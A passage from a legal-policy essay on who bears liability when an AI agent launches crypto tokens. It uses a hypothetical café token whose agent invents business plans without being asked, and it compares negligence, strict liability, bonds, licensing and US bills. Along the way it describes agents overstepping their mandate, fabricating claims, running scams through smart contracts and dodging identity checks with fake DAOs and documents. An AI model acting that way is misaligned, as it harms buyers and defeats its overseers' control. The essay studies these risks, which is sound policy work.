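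An operator who gives up control of an agent but keeps the income is in a weaker legal position. Qu and colleagues describe agents that keep everything they earn, agents that share a wallet with their developer, and agents that send the developer part of any surplus. They expect the versions that pay developers to appear first. Those payments leave a trail to a person and give the developer the financial motive that *Pinter* requires of a seller, although the buyers would still have to attribute the agent's posts to the developer.

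Hu and Rong distinguish cases in which nobody can find a responsible person from cases in which the person is known but can no longer change the system. In the second kind of case, punishing the person may not stop the agent. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, another founder of Tornado Cash, to more than five years in prison, but the protocol kept running.

### Harms that outlast the agent

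Marino and Juels imagine an operator telling an AI agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent then sets up a pyramid scheme in a smart contract. They argue that the blockchain makes this worse than the same fraud run through a bank, because no bank can halt the payments and victims may not even be able to tell whether software created the scheme. The agent can also recruit helpers who have no reason to trust it, because a smart contract pays them automatically when they finish a job.

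The scheme may also continue after its creator is gone. Suppose the café's AI agent writes a bet on the second shop into a smart contract that nobody can change, and then runs out of money. The contract can go on accepting stakes from the public. A judge can order a person to repay those stakes, but a court order can't make the contract repay them unless its code allows it.

Many of the safeguards that Marino and Juels want researchers to explore would therefore have to be in place before anything goes wrong. They include testing agents for a tendency to create scams, limiting what agents can spend, requiring a human signature for some payments, and building a kill switch into contracts that agents deploy. Marino and Juels accept that critics may see only familiar blockchain harms with a new perpetrator, and that blockchains are not perfectly irreversible. After the 2016 attack on The DAO,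 most of Ethereum's users moved to a new version of the ledger that undid the theft, though they would be very unlikely to do that for a café token.

### What could the authorities still reach?

Even an agent that nobody controls depends on businesses that the authorities can find.

| Point of control | What an authority could seek | What might continue |
|---|---|---|
| The person who deployed the agent | Damages, penalties or prosecution | The agent, if that person gave up all control |
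| Trading websites | Removal of the token from their pages | Direct trades with the pool |
| Exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Customers' names and frozen funds | Ether that never reaches an exchange |
| Hosting companies | Shutdown of a machine | Copies on other machines |
| The model developer | An end to the agent's access | A copy of a downloadable model |
| People who receive the fees | Repayment | Fees in a wallet whose key no person holds |

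Hu and Fangting compare these measures to quarantine because they isolate the agent without destroying it. That might be enough for the café token, because buyers who can't see a token on the usual websites are unlikely to buy it, even if the pool still works. If X or Farcaster also suspended the agent's account, few people would see its promises.

Freezing the money is difficult. The issuers of the main stablecoins can block an address, but the café agent's fees would probably arrive partly in WETH, which has no issuer that can freeze it. An agent that spends crypto directly on hosting may never need to use an exchange that checks identities.

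The US government can also bring a case against property. In civil forfeiture, it asks a court for assets connected with a crime, without having to charge their owner. This works well for a wallet whose owner has fled, but less well for the café agent, because the government must still show that a crime took place, and fraud requires someone who intended to deceive.

### Tokens without an issuer in the EU

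The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), adopted in 2023, deals with missing issuers more directly than American law. It covers most tokens that EU law does not already treat as shares or other financial instruments. Anyone who offers one of these tokens to the public must be a legal person, such as a company, and must usually publish a white paper describing the project and its risks. Offers that raise no more than €1 million in 12 months generally need no white paper, but whoever makes them must still be a legal person and must not mislead buyers. A café owner who trades as an individual therefore could not lawfully offer the café token to the public, even on a small scale.

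Recital 22 of MiCA, part of the explanatory text before the rules, says that tokens with "no identifiable issuer" should fall outside the parts of the regulation that govern issuers and offers. Bitcoin is one example. The recital also excludes services that run "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". Exchanges and other companies that provide services for issuerless tokens remain covered.

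MiCA defines issuers and offerors as people, companies or other undertakings, and software is none of these. If nobody asked for the café token and nobody controls the agent that launched it, the offering rules may apply to no one. An exchange that listed the token would still have to follow the rules for exchanges.

However, a token without an "identifiable" issuer could be one that has no issuer or one whose issuer nobody has found. The first reading is better, because under the second an issuer could escape the rules by hiding. A recital also cannot override the rules themselves, which define an offer broadly to include any communication with enough information for people to decide whether to buy. A regulator could argue that someone who released an agent to sell tokens and receives part of its income made the offer through the agent. The case for treating the token as having no issuer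 is strongest when the person who released the agent neither planned token sales nor earned anything from them.

### A company with no human members

The law could give the buyers a company to sue instead of looking for a person behind the agent. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing American law allows software to run a company. According to *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), he relies on the rules for forming an LLC, which do not expressly require human agency.

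In Bayern's plan, a person forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever an algorithm decides. The person transfers the software and its assets to the LLC, then resigns as its only member. The LLC remains a legal person that can own property, make contracts and be sued.

The resignation is the weak point, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thinks that an operating agreement can override this rule in some states, and that elsewhere two LLCs could each be the other's only member. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement. Xu is more doubtful and writes that agents with shell companies still depend on human directors or beneficiaries.

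If the plan worked, the LLC would be the operator and the AI agent would be its tool, so the café's buyers would not need a legal theory that holds the agent itself responsible. The founder could still be liable for setting up a dangerous agent or for promoting its tokens.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts that such companies are legally possible but considers them dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argues that they would be most successful at crime, because there is nobody to imprison. A company would let the software pass as an ordinary business. If one state tightened its rules, the company could move to another, and states that compete for registration fees have little reason to be strict. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. This concern became stronger in March 2025, when the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies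 to report their owners.

Bayern's supporters can reply that an agent with a crypto wallet can do harm without a company, and that a registered company at least gives victims an entity to sue. But registration also makes it easier for the agent to rent offices, hire people and sign contracts. It leaves buyers worse off unless the company has to keep money where a court can reach it.

### Should the agent itself be liable?

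A legislature could go further and make the agent a legal person for limited purposes, without giving it human rights. Qu and colleagues outline a version in which people could sue the agent and courts could fine it or order it to stop. The agent would have to carry insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside in advance to pay claims.

Supporters regard legal personality as a tool that legislators can adapt. A company is a legal person that can own a building but cannot marry, and it does not need feelings to have that status. On this view, an agent could have the duty to pay damages without the rights of a person. The practical reason is that courts need a stable defendant with assets.

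*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a legal entity that would act through many changing AI agents, much as a company acts through changing staff. This would help a victim who cannot tell which of a thousand copies made a promise. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the A-corp as spending money and making contracts on behalf of a user, so the A-corp would suit an agent with a controller better than one without.

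Opponents fear that people would use the agent to avoid liability. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) points out that a company's decisions ultimately trace back to humans, while a separate AI person could let those humans hide behind it. Qu and colleagues share this concern. They argue that the agent should be an additional defendant and that the people who enabled or profited from its deployment should remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. This answers the objection but makes personality less important, since the agent's own liability would matter only when those people were missing or could not pay.

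The agent may not be able to pay either. A court can't open sealed hardware by issuing a judgment, so the money may be out of reach even if the agent's wallet is full. A bond with a bank avoids that problem, but it has to be large enough. If the law required a $50,000 bond for each agent, the bond and $20,000 in recovered fees would together cover 19 percent of the café buyers' $360,000 loss. If one agent launched 13 tokens, as in the PARADOX episode, the buyers of each token might get less than $4,000 from the bond.

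It is also unclear whether liability would deter an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that AI systems have no bodies or feelings through which punishment could work. The Hyperdimensional essay argues that, even without feelings, an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to protect the money and computing power it needs, so the threat of losing them might influence it. The essay proposes giving each agent a permanent identifier, then freezing the assets of agents that commit crimes and shutting those agents out of the legitimate economy. It would let lawful agents continue to trade, because a complete ban might push them towards crime.

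The threat of seizure might deter a capable agent that understands the rules, but the café's agent probably invented the three shops without weighing any consequences. The threat is more likely to deter people who build agents for profit, though not someone who releases an agent as art.

Agents could also cheat the registration system. Hu and Fangting imagine a 2035 technical standard that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. They show how an agent might satisfy it with an empty DAO and identity documents from a grey market. A cash bond would be harder to fake than an owner, but nothing would make an anonymous developer post one.

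### The café token that nobody asked for

Suppose the agent launches the café token without being asked, invents the three shops and keeps all $20,000 in fees. If its operator can still switch it off, the case is an ordinary claim against an operator. If the operator deliberately sealed the agent so that nobody can switch it off, the buyers can also argue that releasing it was negligent, but they still face the usual obstacles to claims over lost money and unregistered securities.

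The café owner is in a much better position than in the main version of the case because the owner neither requested nor received anything. That changes only if the owner adopts the plan or promotes the token for personal gain.

If the agent lost its controller by accident, or nobody can find the person who released it, the buyers may have no one to sue. Section 5 of the Securities Act applies to "any person", which the Act defines to include individuals, companies and other organizations, but not software. An exchange or a promoter could break the law through its own later conduct, but there might be no one legally responsible for the launch. A company like Bayern's would give the buyers a defendant, but it wouldn't increase the amount they could recover from the agent, which is at most $20,000, less whatever the agent had already spent on hosting.

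## Which rule would place responsibility best?

Under present law the café's buyers would probably recover little from anyone, because they lost only money and the token was probably not a security. A better rule would need to give somebody a reason to prevent the loss and leave money to repay buyers when prevention fails. The operator is usually the best placed to prevent the loss, since it can stop a post before anyone reads it, but it may be much too small to repay anybody.

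### What is a $50 check worth?

Suppose that 1 launch in 100 causes a $360,000 loss like the café's. The average loss is then $3,600 per launch. Suppose also that the operator can pay $50 to have each post compared with what the user said, and that this halves the chance of a loss. The $50 check then prevents an average of $1,800 in losses per launch.

American judges sometimes reason about negligence in this way. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. An operator that skipped the $50 check would easily fail Hand's test.

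Whether it runs the check depends on what it would otherwise have to pay. The table assumes that injured buyers always sue and that courts make no mistakes.

| Rule | Operator's average cost per launch without the check | With the check | Does it run the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $50 | No |
| It returns its $10,000 in fees after a loss | $100 | $100 | It has no reason to care |
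| Negligence | $3,600 | $50 | Yes |
| Strict liability | $3,600 | $1,850 | Yes |

Under negligence, an operator that runs the check has been careful, so the buyers bear the remaining $1,800. Under strict liability, the operator bears it. Both rules give the operator a reason to check each token, but only strict liability also gives it a reason to launch fewer.

Both rules work even if most buyers never sue. Strict liability still makes the check worthwhile if buyers recover after 1 loss in 36, and negligence does if they recover after 1 in 72. But the economic loss rule and the recent rulings that tokens are not securities may push the actual recovery rate close to zero, and then the operator behaves as it would with no liability. Letting buyers sue over purely financial losses would therefore affect the operator's behavior more than choosing between negligence and strict liability.

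The example overstates the value of the check in one respect, because most tokens attract hardly any money. On Clanker's busy day in February 2026, checking all 21,870 tokens at $50 each would have cost $1.1 million. Clawnch's agents earned only about $150 per token. The check is worth its cost if more than 1 launch in 3,600 causes a loss as large as the one in the example. Still, a sensible operator would wait until a token had attracted, say, $5,000 before paying for a review, and would block business claims until then.

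### What if the operator has only $100,000 to lose?

A company can't lose more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist and law professor Steven Shavell explained that people who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care to avoid it.

For a single launch under strict liability, the operator now pays an average of $1,000 without the check and $550 with it, including the $50 for the check, so it still runs the check. But halving the risk now saves the operator only $500, so it would refuse a more thorough $600 review that saved buyers the same $1,800. Under negligence, it would pay for that review because taking care removes the whole $1,000. Whatever the rule, buyers who win a $360,000 judgment collect only $100,000.

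A launch bot makes the problem far worse because it launches many tokens. Suppose it launches 1,000 before any lawsuit ends, which is plausible given that the pump.fun case has already lasted almost two years. At least one large loss is practically certain without checks and still 99.3 percent likely with them. Under strict liability, the operator would spend $50,000 on checks to improve its chance of keeping $100,000 by less than 1 percentage point, so it has no financial reason to run them. Under negligence it does, because $50,000 of checks protects the whole $100,000. Above 2,000 launches, negligence no longer gives it a financial reason either, because the checks cost more than the operator could lose.

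Owners can also choose to have only $100,000 in the company, by paying out the fees as they arrive.

### Strict liability or negligence?

The best evidence for strict liability is that negligence is so hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the records of design, training and safety decisions. It adds that those laboratories use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can't test or fix the AI model. Its model bill would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm, so it would not cover $360,000 in trading losses.

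Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks fault is easier to prove than it seems. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. Similarly, the buyers would not need evidence from the model's training to show that a post announcing three shops nobody planned was false, and that the operator published it without asking the owner.

Strict liability also has a particular weakness with tokens. Much of the café buyers' money went to earlier traders, so the $360,000 is largely a transfer from some people to others. If an operator had to repay every trading loss, a trader could sell high from one wallet, buy at the same price with another, and claim the second wallet's loss from the operator. Honest buyers would also have less reason to be careful, because they could keep their gains and recover their losses. So the operator should have to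 pay only when the loss involved more than a fall in price, such as a false statement or an instrument nobody could lawfully offer.

The most attractive compromise is a duty of care with the burden of proof reversed, so that the operator pays for losses caused by its agent's false statements unless it proves that it took reasonable care. Congress already reversed the burden in Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which makes a seller prove that it could not have discovered a false statement. Extending that rule to the operators of AI agents, and to tokens that are not securities, would give the operator a reason to run the check and keep a record of it. Each buyer would still have to show that the statement caused the loss, which addresses the case of the trader with two wallets.

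Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold AI developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would instead impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Either draft could help the café's buyers, but only if "harm" includes lost money.

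The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would make unreasonable limits on liability between a developer and the business that deploys its system unenforceable, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A café operator that had accepted a low cap in the model developer's standard terms could then recover more. The bill would also let a court hold the deployer liable in the developer's place. But a deployer could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). That would make damages easier to collect, because the developer is probably much richer, but it would be poor for prevention, because the deployer could have run the $50 check and might still leave the case.

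A bill proposed by Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead shield developers from liability, but PYMNTS reports that it covers only the use of AI by licensed professionals. It would therefore not apply to a café owner launching a token.

### Could insurance or a bond cover the loss?

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for people who can cause more harm than they can pay for, which is why drivers must carry it. An insurer that has to cover the full $360,000 must charge at least $3,600 per launch if the operator skips the check and $1,800 if the operator runs it. The operator with $100,000 then saves as much by running the check as a rich one would, so it runs the check, provided the insurer can verify that it did.

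That is hard because nobody has a reliable figure for how often launch bots invent business plans, whereas car insurers have decades of accident records. Losses may also arrive together. If a model update makes a bot promise buybacks in 50 launches in one week, the bill is $18 million, and every operator that rents the same model may claim at once.

A bond is simpler because the money is already set aside, but it would have to grow with the number of launches. A $360,000 bond covers the loss from one café, while 1,000 launches would produce about five such losses even with the check. A bank holding the bond also has less reason than an insurer to monitor the operator.

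Neither a bond nor an insurance policy replaces a liability rule. Liability insurance pays when the insured person is legally responsible, so if courts keep dismissing buyers' claims, the policy will be cheap and pay nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) recommends studying how to combine approaches to liability for AI agents. That seems right here, because a duty of care gives the operator a reason to be careful, and a bond or policy gives it the means to pay.

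### Licences and identity checks

A licence would let a regulator inspect the $50 check before anyone loses money. It could require an operator to hold capital, log what its agent does, get the user's approval for factual claims, and have a working off switch. Unlike the liability rules, licensing does not depend on hundreds of small buyers finding a lawyer.

Licensing would cost small operators more per launch. If complying cost $200,000 a year, an operator with 4,000 launches a year would pay $50 per launch, while one with 100 would pay $2,000, more than the check saves. Licensing could therefore leave the business to a few large companies. It also has no effect on an operator abroad that ignores it, unless trading websites refuse unlicensed tokens.

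Identity checks address a narrower problem. Banks must follow "know your customer" rules, and people in the industry have begun to talk about "know your agent". In the usual design, a trusted party checks who is behind an AI agent and issues a digital credential that links that person to the agent's wallet. An exchange or a launch contract could then reject wallets without a credential.

A credential would make it more likely that somebody pays, though it would not have stopped the café's agent from inventing three shops. Under strict liability, if buyers can identify the operator after 1 loss in 50, the check is worth $36 to the operator, which is less than it costs. Its value rises to $360 if they can identify the operator after 1 loss in 5.

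Two bills in Congress come close to this. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want NIST, the federal standards agency, to write standards for identifying agents so that companies know "exactly who's behind them". NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organizations. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). An operator that wants to avoid its buyers would not volunteer for either.

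Credentials can also leak or change hands. On Moltbook, people with stolen access keys posted as other people's bots. Because every payment on a blockchain is public, a leaked list of names and wallets would reveal every payment those people had made from those wallets. Buyers should therefore have to show a court a reason before they can learn a name.

### Can the agent refuse?

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose building AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to whoever instructs them and indifferent to everyone else. They think the law can impose duties on an AI agent without giving it rights or making it a legal person.

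Only this proposal might still work after an operator has lost control, because the restraint is in the agent. It also takes effect before an irreversible transaction is made. An agent asked to offer the public a bet on the café's second shop should be able to recognize an unlicensed swap and decline.

Tokens are harder, because an agent can follow the law only where the law is clear. Judges Torres and Rakoff disagreed about the same kind of sale within three weeks of each other. An agent that refused every launch that a judge might call a securities offering would refuse many lawful ones. Users can also lie to the agent about having a lease for a new shop, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to train the refusals out. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, so developers evidently can't yet guarantee this sort of restraint.

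For the café, it would have been enough to require the agent to refuse to state facts about the business that its owner had not supplied. The agent did not need to understand *Howey* to do that. Developers can test for such refusals, and operators facing liability would have a reason to choose models that pass.

| Proposal | Who pays | What it prevents best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The operator, for every covered loss | Careless launches, and too many launches | The operator can't pay, or traders invent losses |
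| Negligence | The operator if careless, otherwise the buyers | Skipping a cheap, well-known check | Buyers cannot prove fault, or the law ignores lost money |
| Licensing | The operator in advance, and its customers through higher fees | Unsafe services opening at all | Small firms leave and foreign ones ignore it |
| Identity checks | The operator and users, in money and privacy | Anonymous fraud | Fake or stolen credentials |
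| Insurance or a bond | The insurer or the bond, funded by the operator | Judgments that nobody can pay | Losses arrive together, or no one is liable |
| Law-following agents | The developer, in training and lost business | Plainly unlawful acts | Unclear law, deceived agents and altered models |

### What are officials proposing?

Most official attention has gone to agents that trade, which raise a different problem from agents that issue. The main victim of a trading agent's mistake is usually the person who chose to use it and who has a contract with somebody, whereas the victims of a bad token issued by an agent are strangers.

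CFTC Chairman Michael Selig came closest to the issuing question on 28 October 2026, at the first of the Frontier Forums, a series of public roundtables that the CFTC (2026) had announced in September. He imagined a refrigerator that launches a memecoin, stakes ether and puts the rewards toward groceries, as EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports. He asked whether the refrigerator's developer must register, who is responsible for what it does, and how a regulator would find the customer behind its trades. He said existing rules assume that regulators can identify every participant and its role.

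He did not answer those questions. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* says he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views. A CFTC registration rule would matter most for an agent that writes derivatives, such as the bet on the second shop. For the refrigerator's memecoin, the agency could pursue little beyond fraud and manipulation.

In June 2026, House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about AI agents that trade through retail brokerages. The brokerages warn in their disclosures that they do not supervise or audit these agents. The questions include what liability the developers bear, when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether Congress needs to act. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports that the SEC had published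 no reply by 13 August, two weeks after the deadline. A reply on registration could affect launch bots that deal in securities, but the letter does not cover who the issuer is when an agent creates a token. Some of the safeguards it lists, especially approval procedures and transaction logs, would also work well for agents that create tokens.

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law will work better than new rules. On 9 October the administration's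 AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

Lawsuits have the advantage that a court can respond to facts no rule-writer imagined, but they work only if the victim has a claim. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Stanciuc quotes, warns that current law might hold nobody liable when an AI agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. The café's buyers are already close to having nobody they can hold liable, partly because the SEC has taken most meme coins out of securities law.

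Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal hacking statute. Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under the bill, as described in 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The bill does not cover token launches, but the same two tests would suit them quite well if applied to agents that invent claims to investors rather than agents that hack.

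Warner's AI AGENT Act would affect the café owner more than the buyers. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), an agent with access to a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner" toward that person. An agent that commits the café's future revenue without asking has arguably failed to do so. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user.

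### Should regulators wait?

In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), SEC Chairman Paul Atkins makes the best official case for waiting before writing new rules. He recalls that when electronic trading systems spread in the 1990s, the SEC answered individual requests for several years before writing rules tailored to those systems. He thinks a rule written around today's models would become outdated. He also blames regulators' hostility for driving crypto business abroad, where the exchange FTX grew and then collapsed. He says firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy.

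Early crypto enforcement supports him better than FTX does, since FTX's executives took customers' money, which is fraud anywhere. In 2023 LBRY, which ran a working video-sharing network, announced that it was closing after it lost a registration case in which the SEC had not alleged fraud. In 2024 a federal court in Utah ordered the SEC to pay about $1.8 million in legal costs because its lawyers had misled the court to freeze the assets of DEBT Box, a crypto business. The SEC fought Ripple for almost five years over a token it now calls a digital commodity, and an appeals court ruled against the Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash. These reversals came too late for developers who had already spent years paying lawyers or had left the country.

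On the other side, waiting no longer means that agencies watch closely and step in when something goes wrong. After the administration changed, the SEC brought no new crypto cases for the rest of its 2025 fiscal year, according to Covington's *SEC focused on fraud as actions markedly declined in 2025* (2025). The *Letter to SEC on enforcement* (2026) quotes a Senate hearing at which a questioner told Atkins that the agency had brought fewer new actions than at any time in a decade. Atkins replied that he was not sure what data the questioner was using. The private claims that might have replaced agency enforcement have been failing in court, and buyers who might have a claim under the Securities Act have only a year to bring it.

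The comparison with the 1990s is also weaker than Atkins suggests. Registered brokers ran most of those electronic systems, so the SEC knew who they were and could read their records while it decided how to regulate them. It doesn't have that information about launch bots. In the example, an operator that runs 1,000 launches a month and skips the check costs its buyers an extra $1.8 million every month. Those losses would continue while a regulator waited for better data, and it may turn out that nobody kept the data.

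Early enforcement mostly hurt people who had written software or sold tokens under unclear rules. That is a good reason to leave protocol developers alone and to keep waiting to decide what counts as a security, but a much weaker reason to leave alone a company that collects a fee on every trade and lets a language model publish claims about businesses it has no information about. Congress could require that company to keep logs, get its user's approval for factual claims and post a bond that grows with its launches, without deciding whether a token is a security.
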